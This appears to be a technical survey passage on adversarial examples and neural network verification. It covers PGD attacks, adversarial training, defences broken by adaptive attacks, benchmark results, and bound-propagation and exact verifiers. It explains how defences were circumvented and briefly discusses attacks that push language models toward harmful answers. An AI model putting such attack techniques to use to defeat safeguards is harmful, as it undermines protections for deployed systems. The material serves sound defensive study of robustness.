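The standard white-box evasion attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original input or a random point near it, and repeatedly takes a small step that should increase the network's loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. If a step leaves the allowed set, the attack moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. For the ℓ∞ norm, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

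x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + α · sign(∇L(x(k))) ).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

In the small network from the first section, the attacker wants y to exceed 2.5, so y can serve as the loss. Suppose the attack starts at (0.5, 0.2) with a step size of 0.4. Both neurons are active there, with values 0.7 and 0.3, so y = 1. While both stay active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, so the gradient is (2, 0) and its sign is (1, 0). The first step goes to (0.9, 0.2), where y = 1.8. The second would go to (1.3, 0.2), which is outside the square, so the projection moves it back to (1, 0.2), where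 y = 2. Further steps change nothing. The margin at this point is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, the same upper bound that the test at (1, 1) gave in the first section.

If the attack starts at (−0.5, 0.2) instead, both neurons are inactive, so y and its gradient are zero and the attack never moves. It ends with a margin of 2.5, which makes the network look far safer than it did from the first start. This flat region fills a quarter of the square, so the chance that ten random starts all land in it is about one in a million. This is why evaluators restart PGD many times. On a large network, however, nobody knows in advance how much of the allowed set is flat.

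### Adversarial training

If an attack can find bad inputs, a developer can train on them. Mądry and colleagues put this idea in the form that most later work uses. With θ for the network's weights and (x, y) for a training example and its label, adversarial training seeks

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In each round, the developer runs PGD on a batch of examples, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples. A classical theorem by Danskin justifies using the gradient at the worst-case input, but it requires an exact maximum and a smooth loss. PGD doesn't guarantee the first, and ReLU networks don't have the second. Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure reduced the adversarial loss steadily anyway.

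Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD at a radius of 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven-step PGD and 45.8% with twenty-step PGD. The network was the same in each test, so accuracy was higher under the weaker attacks only because they missed adversarial examples.

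Network size also mattered. Some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, which is the useless kind of robustness mentioned in the first section. Training against FGSM at large radii also failed, because the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

Mądry and colleagues described the min-max problem as specifying a security guarantee. A low worst-case loss would provide one, but PGD finds only a lower bound on that loss. As evidence that the bound was close, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated inputs with higher loss might exist. Certified training, covered in a later section, avoids this problem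 by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### The record of broken defences

Adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy, so researchers proposed many alternatives, most of which failed when other researchers attacked them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. The creators of all nine had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which means they made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The flat quarter of the small network has the same effect by accident.

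They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the attack limits specified for each defence. Without any added adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences and to 5% and 9% for two others. The partially broken defence kept 55% accuracy. The other two of the nine defences used forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' network, kept 47% accuracy, close to the figure they had reported.

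The attacks were fairly simple. Some defences passed each image through a filter g, which had no usable derivative, before the classifier f. Such a filter returns an image much like its input, so an attacker can run the whole system forwards but treat the derivative of g as 1 when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

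Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on the size of its changes. They warned that the signs don't cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) repeat the warning in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

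By 2020, evaluation practice had improved greatly. Developers tested nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, which they designed for each particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using existing techniques. For most, accuracy fell to that of an undefended or baseline model. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

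Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all of them doesn't show how often defences fail in general. They did report every defence they had selected, so they left out none that survived. The result is most damaging to the original evaluations, because competent researchers had tried to break their own defences and reviewers had accepted those attempts, yet outsiders then did better with well-known tools.

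One of the thirteen, *k-winners-take-all*, replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then make the outputs jump, which its designers intended to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues note that when a loss is hard to differentiate, an attack that uses only the model's scores sometimes works better. A sound verifier doesn't share this weakness of gradient-based attacks, because its bounds hold however irregular the loss is.

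### Standard attacks and current results

After these failures, researchers needed a way to test defences that didn't depend on how hard the inventor of each defence had tried to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores.

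The new versions of PGD fix two common causes of failure. One is ordinary PGD's fixed step size, which can make a network look robust if it is chosen poorly. The improved version starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

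The other problem is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence approaches 100%. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can push the confidence so high that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published defence with almost no non-zero gradients. PGD became much more effective once they divided the scores by a constant. Their alternative loss is

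−(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Rescaling the scores multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so it has no effect.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

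*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, which also records the result of any stronger attack found. The table gives the leaderboard's top two entries for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, both at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Test set and entry | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
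|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first: adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, second: MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, first: adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, second: MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. Judged by AutoAttack alone, it would rank first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists. But an adaptive attack using the approximate gradients described above lowered its robust accuracy by more than two points on CIFAR-10, and the same kind of attack moved it from first to second on CIFAR-100. These corrections are small compared with those of 2018, but they support the view that AutoAttack is only a minimum test.

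On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports is 62.12%, at a radius of 4/255. This result also comes from a MeanSparse model, so it may be slightly too high. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 73.71%, and the real gain is probably larger because the earlier figure came from a weaker attack. An attacker can still turn the leading network's correct answer into a wrong one on about one in five test images.

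Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, a loss that papers rarely show. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, since the average gap was 7.9 points among the 41 models for which Bunzel had a figure for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gaps were 29.5 and 14.0 points, although only ten models had an exact match.

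### Do norm balls describe real attackers?

These figures all concern attackers who change every pixel by a tiny amount, but real attackers often use other methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing page detector that sent pages it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, with methods including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

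None of these changes is small in the ℓ∞ norm. Even shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change some pixels almost completely, although a person would barely notice. A large radius creates the opposite problem. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, from which no classifier could recover the label. Distance in pixel values is therefore a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing.

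*Ares* (2022), which presents a framework for simulating attackers and defenders, calls the usual threat model unmotivating and cites a survey in which one organisation said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training does not transfer across threat models, and that no existing defence is scalable, provable and robust in practice to the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

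Defenders of norm balls reply that they are a minimal test, because a network that fails when someone changes its input imperceptibly will also fail against an attacker who can make those changes and others. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within a norm ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and add that it let researchers compare methods quantitatively. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also gives a scientific reason to study robustness, treating the gap between humans and machines on adversarial inputs as a measure of progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture.

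This reply works well when the attacker controls the digital input, as with an uploaded image. It is weaker when the attacker wears a wig in front of a camera and cannot set individual pixels. In that case, security may not require resistance to tiny pixel changes. The reply also does not justify presenting a high score within a norm ball as evidence that a product is secure.

### Problems that are harder to state

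Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks has moved from a narrow problem that it never solved to broader ones that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label while keeping the image within a stated distance of the original. With a language model, the attacker usually wants a harmful answer, and "harmful" has no formal definition. The input also has no natural limit, because developers want the model to avoid such answers whatever anyone types.

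The search for attacks is harder too. Text consists of discrete symbols, so an attack can't make the small continuous steps that PGD relies on. Rando and colleagues report that people still found more damaging inputs by hand than automated methods did. A failed automated search is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than it was for images. A second language model often judges whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can also be wrong or open to attack. Companies may also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

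The position paper by Rando and colleagues argues from case studies and sets out several opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have turned from a toy problem to real security. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in the average case, but see little improvement in the worst case, which is what matters against a determined attacker.

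They recommend that researchers state whether they are demonstrating a real danger or trying to advance scientific understanding. An attack that demonstrates a real danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For advancing scientific understanding, they favour narrow problems with formal definitions, such as those that norm balls provided for images. Verification needs a formal specification, so it can begin only with a problem of this second kind.

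## Bounding a network's outputs by over-approximation

In the small network, where y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the largest output found so far is 2 and the best proved upper bound is 4, so the limit of 2.5 is still unproved. Incomplete verifiers try to tighten this bound by replacing the exact set of values in each layer with a simpler set that contains it.

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, applied it to neural networks. The designer of an analysis first chooses an abstract domain, a family of shapes that a computer can store compactly, such as boxes. Each abstract element a stands for a set of points, written γ(a). Every operation f in the network then needs an abstract transformer f#, which takes one shape and returns another. *Zonotopic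 Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition for a sound transformer:

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every abstract element a.

The new shape must contain every value that f can produce from the old one, and it may contain more.

Soundness follows by induction over the layers. The first shape contains all the allowed inputs. If the shape before a layer contains every value that can reach it, the condition guarantees the same for the shape after it. The output shape therefore contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs, so if the whole shape satisfies the postcondition, the property holds. *TorchLean* (2026) gives a computer-checked version of this argument for intervals.

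### Intervals and zonotopes

The simplest domain gives each neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and ignores all relations between neurons. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ the same matrix with its positive entries set to 0. An affine layer then turns bounds l and u into

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

and the ReLU turns these into max(l′, 0) and max(u′, 0). This takes four matrix-vector products per layer, so it costs about as much as running the network on a few inputs.

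In the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2], so both hidden neurons lie in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. But y cannot reach 4, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to equal 2, which would make x1 = 2, outside its range of [−1, 1]. The possible pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), which has half the area of the square that the intervals allow.

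A zonotope represents some of these relations. It is a set of vectors c + Ge, where c is the centre, G is a matrix of generators, and each entry of e varies freely between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same entry of e can't vary independently. An affine layer Wx + b maps the zonotope exactly to another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. The range of neuron i is c(i) plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of G.

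The ReLU bends the set, so the result is no longer a zonotope when a neuron is unstable. The standard transformer, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, used in their DeepZ system, encloses the bend between two parallel lines. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u], it sets

h = λz + μ + μe′, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2,

where e′ is a new entry that also varies between −1 and 1.

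For the small network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 1/2:

h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2

The e2 terms cancel, which can't happen with intervals, and y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves from the interval's 4 to 3, but the lower bound is worse than the interval's 0, even though a sum of two ReLUs can't be negative. Intervals lose precision only in the affine layers, because a ReLU turns a box into a box, while zonotopes lose precision only in the ReLUs. A verifier can run both and keep the better bound on each side. That gives [0, 3], which still doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5, although the true range is [0, 2].

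### DeepPoly and CROWN

Instead of two parallel lines, a verifier can use one line above the ReLU and a different one below it. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u],

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Linear bound propagation starts at the output and works backwards. To find an upper bound on y, it replaces each hidden neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the affine layer that feeds those neurons, and repeats until only the inputs remain. This gives an inequality y ≤ A·x + d. On an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0, the right-hand side is at most A·x0 + d + ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. Each neuron's lines depend on its bounds l and u, so the verifier must first run the same procedure, or a faster one, for every hidden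 neuron.

Both upper lines in the small network are z/2 + 1. Substituting them gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The lower bound is y ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2), and the minimum of the right-hand side on the square is −2 times the larger of α1 and α2. When both slopes are 1/2, this minimum is −1, which matches the zonotope's bound. It is −2 when both slopes are 1, and 0 when both are 0.

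Researchers in machine learning and programming languages arrived at these bounds within months of each other. In machine learning, Fast-Lin (2018) gave the two lines the same slope. CROWN, described in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), let the lower slope vary from neuron to neuron. Its stated aim was to find a certified lower bound on the smallest change that fools a network. In programming languages, DeepZ also used equal slopes, and its successor, DeepPoly, dropped that restriction. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, January 2019) describes DeepPoly as a new abstract domain that combines polyhedra with intervals. CROWN also allowed quadratic bounds, and DeepPoly was designed for floating-point arithmetic, but *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026)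 treats the two as equivalent analyses.

### Optimised slopes

Any lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. The original methods used a rule of thumb, usually choosing whichever of 0 and 1 left the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. α-CROWN starts with such a choice, then adjusts the slopes by gradient steps that tighten the certified bound, resetting any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. PGD uses the same kind of projected step to search for an adversarial input. A poor search by α-CROWN, however, only makes the bound looser, because every allowed choice of slopes gives a sound bound.

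*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with no optimisation steps, and notes that each step takes a full backward pass. In the small network, optimisation can raise the lower bound from −2 to 0. It can't improve the upper bound of 3, because both hidden neurons have positive coefficients in y, so the calculation uses only their upper lines. In a deeper network, the slope of a neuron's lower line also affects the upper bound if the neuron's accumulated coefficient is negative.

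### The triangle relaxation and its dual

A verifier that can afford a linear-programming solver need not choose a single lower line. It can require all three of

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. The linear programme represents the affine layers exactly, as equations.

For the small network, the triangle relaxation gives [0, 3]. The upper bound occurs at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both neurons receive an input of 1. The real network has h1 = h2 = 1 there, but the relaxation allows both to be 1.5. This upper bound is no tighter than the one from linear bound propagation, although on larger networks the triangle relaxation often gives a tighter one.

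Star sets, which Singh and colleagues list among the domains for neural networks in their 2025 monograph, can represent the same triangles. Like a zonotope, a star set has the form c + Ve, but the entries of e can satisfy any linear constraints instead of only lying between −1 and 1. For each unstable neuron, the verifier adds one entry to e and the three inequalities that define its triangle. Star sets are more precise than zonotopes but slower, because finding a neuron's range requires solving a linear programme instead of computing a sum.

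Every linear programme also has a dual, in which the unknowns are multipliers for the constraints. In the small network, the proof that y ≤ 3 adds the two upper-line inequalities to x1 ≤ 1, each with a multiplier of 1. Any other valid set of multipliers gives a correct bound, though perhaps a looser one, so an algorithm can stop before it finds the best set. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used this fact in 2018 to compute bounds in one backward pass, without a solver. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this pass becomes Fast-Lin or CROWN, depending on the choice of lower slopes.

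### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues also proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input z, can give tighter bounds than solving the triangle relaxation exactly. Working with the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem doesn't help either, because they proved that it has the same optimum.

They then measured how far this limit lies from the truth. The tightest version of the relaxation requires solving linear programmes to bound every hidden neuron as well as the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table gives some of the results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It shows accuracies, converted from the error rates that Salman and colleagues reported.

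| Training method and radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by an exact solver | Certified by the best triangle relaxation | Certified by Wong and Kolter's dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Ordinary training, 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Training on the dual bound, 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

The exact solver had an hour per image and often ran out of time on the first two networks. Even so, on the adversarially trained network it certified 27 percentage points more than the best triangle relaxation, so a weak attack can't explain those 27 points of the relaxation's shortfall. The best triangle relaxation took much more computation than the quick dual method but gained only about 10 points over it.

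A second experiment compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for those trained on the dual bound. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all models. These ratios are weaker evidence than the table because they come from only ten images per data set and PGD may have missed closer adversarial examples.

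Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier may not matter much if developers train networks to suit the relaxation, as the last row suggests. It matters more for networks that someone else has already trained.

### Relaxations that pass the barrier

The barrier applies to relaxations that treat a neuron as a function of z alone. In the small network, z is x1 + x2 for the first neuron, and treating x1 and x2 separately gives the better inequality h1 ≤ 1 + x2, which holds because both x1 + x2 and 0 are at most 1 + x2. Likewise, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which is exact and proves the property.

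*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this kind. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so the method looks for those that tighten the bound most. Its fast version, which needs no linear-programming solver, gave better results than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

A verifier can also get past the barrier by relaxing several neurons together. In the small network, h1 + h2 equals 2x1 if both neurons are active, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The sum is at most 2 in all four cases, so the verifier can add the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Relaxing each neuron separately with a triangle does not imply this inequality. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) generalises the idea in k-ReLU, which relaxes up to k neurons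 of a layer together. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that, on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, k-ReLU certified 506 regions, compared with 316 for RefineZono, which relaxes neurons separately.

Semidefinite relaxations use the fact that h = ReLU(z) exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = hz. The last condition contains products of variables, so the relaxation collects all such products in a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which is a convex condition. This in effect replaces each variable with a vector and each product with a dot product.

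For the small network, let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Adding the conditions h1² = h1(x1 + x2) and h2² = h2(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 as vectors of length at most 1, gives

(‖s‖² + ‖d‖²)/2 ≤ ‖s‖ + ‖d‖,

which is the same as (‖s‖ − 1)² + (‖d‖ − 1)² ≤ 2. So ‖s‖, and therefore y, is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This bound isn't exact, but it is low enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

### Limits and uses of multi-neuron relaxations

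k-ReLU left open whether a verifier that relaxed enough neurons together would always find the exact bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that it would not, even if it treated every neuron in a layer jointly and optimally.

In one example, the first layer's outputs (u1, u2) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore can't prove any lower bound above 0. For other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large. The result also holds for relaxations that treat any fixed number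 of layers together, and for activations such as the sigmoid.

Mao and colleagues also found two ways to recover exact bounds. The first is to rewrite the network with extra ReLUs that leave its function unchanged, but this never works when each neuron is relaxed separately. The second is to split the input set into convex pieces. Relaxing neurons jointly requires fewer pieces than relaxing them separately.

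Relaxing every neuron jointly can take so long that it defeats the purpose. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) jointly relax only two or three neurons in one layer, chosen by a score that estimates where separate bounds are loosest. For d chosen neurons, their method generates 3^d − 2d − 1 joint inequalities, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They added it to the first bounding step of Marabou, an exact verifier that Katz helped develop, and allowed just under four hours per query.

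Using this partial method, Marabou settled 301 of 344 robustness queries on small MNIST networks. It settled 202 with DeepPoly bounds alone and 94 with joint relaxations of nearly all neurons. On one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the partial method settled 98 queries and DeepPoly settled 33. But on a network that combined ReLUs with multiplication and softmax, relaxing nearly all neurons worked best, settling 36 queries while the partial method settled 29. The best number of neurons to relax jointly therefore depends on the network.

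Combining semidefinite relaxations with bound propagation has also made them more practical. They are most useful when the allowed inputs form an ℓ2 ball, since a box that encloses the ball also contains many inputs that aren't allowed. In 100 dimensions, the box's corners are 10 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this geometric loss and distinguishes it from functional loss, which comes from poor linear bounds over the chosen region. α-CROWN has no functional loss on a box, so tuning its slopes further can't make up for a region that is too large.

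An earlier method, SDP-CROWN (2025), replaced the box with its intersection with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. But a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and enclosing the tilted ellipsoid in an aligned one loses some of the precision gained. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and replace the computationally demanding semidefinite condition with a simpler one that implies it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, their method raised verified accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations by 17% to 57.5% over the best previous methods. These networks had not been constrained to change slowly with their inputs, a constraint that SDP-CROWN needed.

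### Cost and tightness

Li and colleagues ranked the main approaches by tightness, using their own benchmark and published results. The table gives their ranks, where a higher number means tighter bounds, and the results for the small network. Methods that bound only how fast a network's output can change have rank 1. The computation required is given for a network with l layers of w neurons each, and the last column shows the largest image set on which researchers had certified a radius of at least 1/255.

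| Approach | Rank | Bounds on y in the small network | Worst-case cost | Largest image set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | [0, 4] | lw² | Tiny ImageNet |
| Zonotopes | 3 | [−1, 3] | lw³ | Tiny ImageNet |
| Linear bound propagation | 4 | [0, 3] with the best slopes | lw³ | Tiny ImageNet |
| Dual methods | 4 | [0, 3] with the best multipliers | lw³ | Tiny ImageNet |
| Triangle relaxation | 5 | [0, 3] | polynomial | CIFAR-10 |
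| Semidefinite relaxation | 6 | [0, 2.41] | polynomial | CIFAR-10 |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | 7 | [0, 2] | lw³ to 2^(lw) | CIFAR-10 |

The ranks describe typical behaviour, so they don't hold for every bound on every network. Zonotopes rank above intervals but give a worse lower bound here. Linear bound propagation would fall below both if it used lower slopes of 1. The comparison between ranks 3 and 5 assumes that the methods start from the same ranges for the hidden neurons.

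Polynomial-time methods can still be too slow in practice. Li and colleagues report that the full triangle relaxation takes hours to days for one image on a typical CIFAR-10 model. Semidefinite methods took from several hours to a day on networks of about a thousand neurons, even with a specialised solver, while exact verifiers finished in minutes. Li and colleagues therefore advised against semidefinite methods, but their advice predates the hybrids that combine these methods with bound propagation.

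Linear bound propagation now runs on much larger networks than those in the table. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that precomputes every part of the analysis that depends only on a network's architecture, then compiles the rest for graphics processors. Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons in this analysis. The largest network that any competing implementation of DeepPoly finished had about 968,000 neurons.

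An analysis can finish without producing bounds tight enough to prove a property. Each layer's over-approximation widens the ranges that the next layer starts from, and Li and colleagues found that linear relaxations could not certify useful robustness for networks with more than about ten layers. Scepter's speed is most clearly useful when a verifier splits the input set and repeats the analysis on each part. In one such test, with a limit of 25 seconds per property, the verifier proved 68 properties with Scepter that it timed out on with auto_LiRPA, an established library for bound propagation.

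## Exact verification by search

Relaxing each neuron of the small network separately gives y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. An exact verifier closes this kind of gap by splitting the problem into cases in which ReLUs become linear. For the small network, it can first split on the sign of x1 + x2, the input to the first neuron.

If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2. The upper line for the second neuron gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so the property holds in this case. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, and the same line gives

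y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1,

which is 3 at (1, 1). The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the sign of x1 − x2. When x1 − x2 ≥ 0, y = 2x1 ≤ 2. When x1 − x2 ≤ 0, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. All three final cases have a bound of 2, which proves the property.

The network has four activation patterns, but the proof needed only three cases because one bound covered both states of the second neuron when the first was inactive. On a large network, whether a search finishes depends on combining cases in this way. Researchers have built such searches into logic solvers and integer-programming solvers, and have also written dedicated programs for neural networks.

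### Reluplex: splitting as a last resort

Logic solvers for software usually have one part that chooses between cases and another that checks whether the linear constraints in the chosen cases can all hold at once. The obvious way to encode a ReLU with input z and output h is as two cases, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Albarghouthi points out that the solver may then try every combination of cases, calling the simplex algorithm exponentially many times.

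Reluplex delays these choices. It keeps a current value for every variable and allows a neuron's z and h to disagree for a while. It then repeats the following steps:

1. If a variable is outside its bounds, correct it with the ordinary moves of the simplex algorithm, which keep all the linear equations true.
2. If every variable is within its bounds but some h differs from max(z, 0), change z or h so that they agree. This may push other variables out of bounds.
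3. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split on it.

The search ends with "sat" when it finds values that satisfy all the constraints, and with "unsat" when the linear constraints contradict one another in every case. Reluplex tightens the bounds on each z as it searches, so it doesn't have to split on a neuron whose z can no longer change sign.

Suppose Reluplex searches the small network for an input that gives y ≥ 2.5. It might begin with h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5 while x1 and x2 are both 0. The first neuron then has an output of 2 but an input of 0. Raising that input to 2 requires x1 = x2 = 1, which leaves the second neuron with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Moving x2 to 0.5 repairs the second neuron but lowers the first neuron's input to 1.5, which no longer matches its output of 2. Because no violating input exists, repairs can never succeed, so Reluplex has to split the problem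 into cases. It finds a contradiction in each of the three cases above. When a violating input does exist, repairs alone may find it, as in Katz and colleagues' worked example.

### The collision-avoidance experiment

The networks in the 2017 experiment came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they replaced with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

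Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit on each. Two of the four logic solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison didn't test how well the solvers prove that none exists.

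They then checked ten properties of the kind a designer would care about. The table gives five of them.

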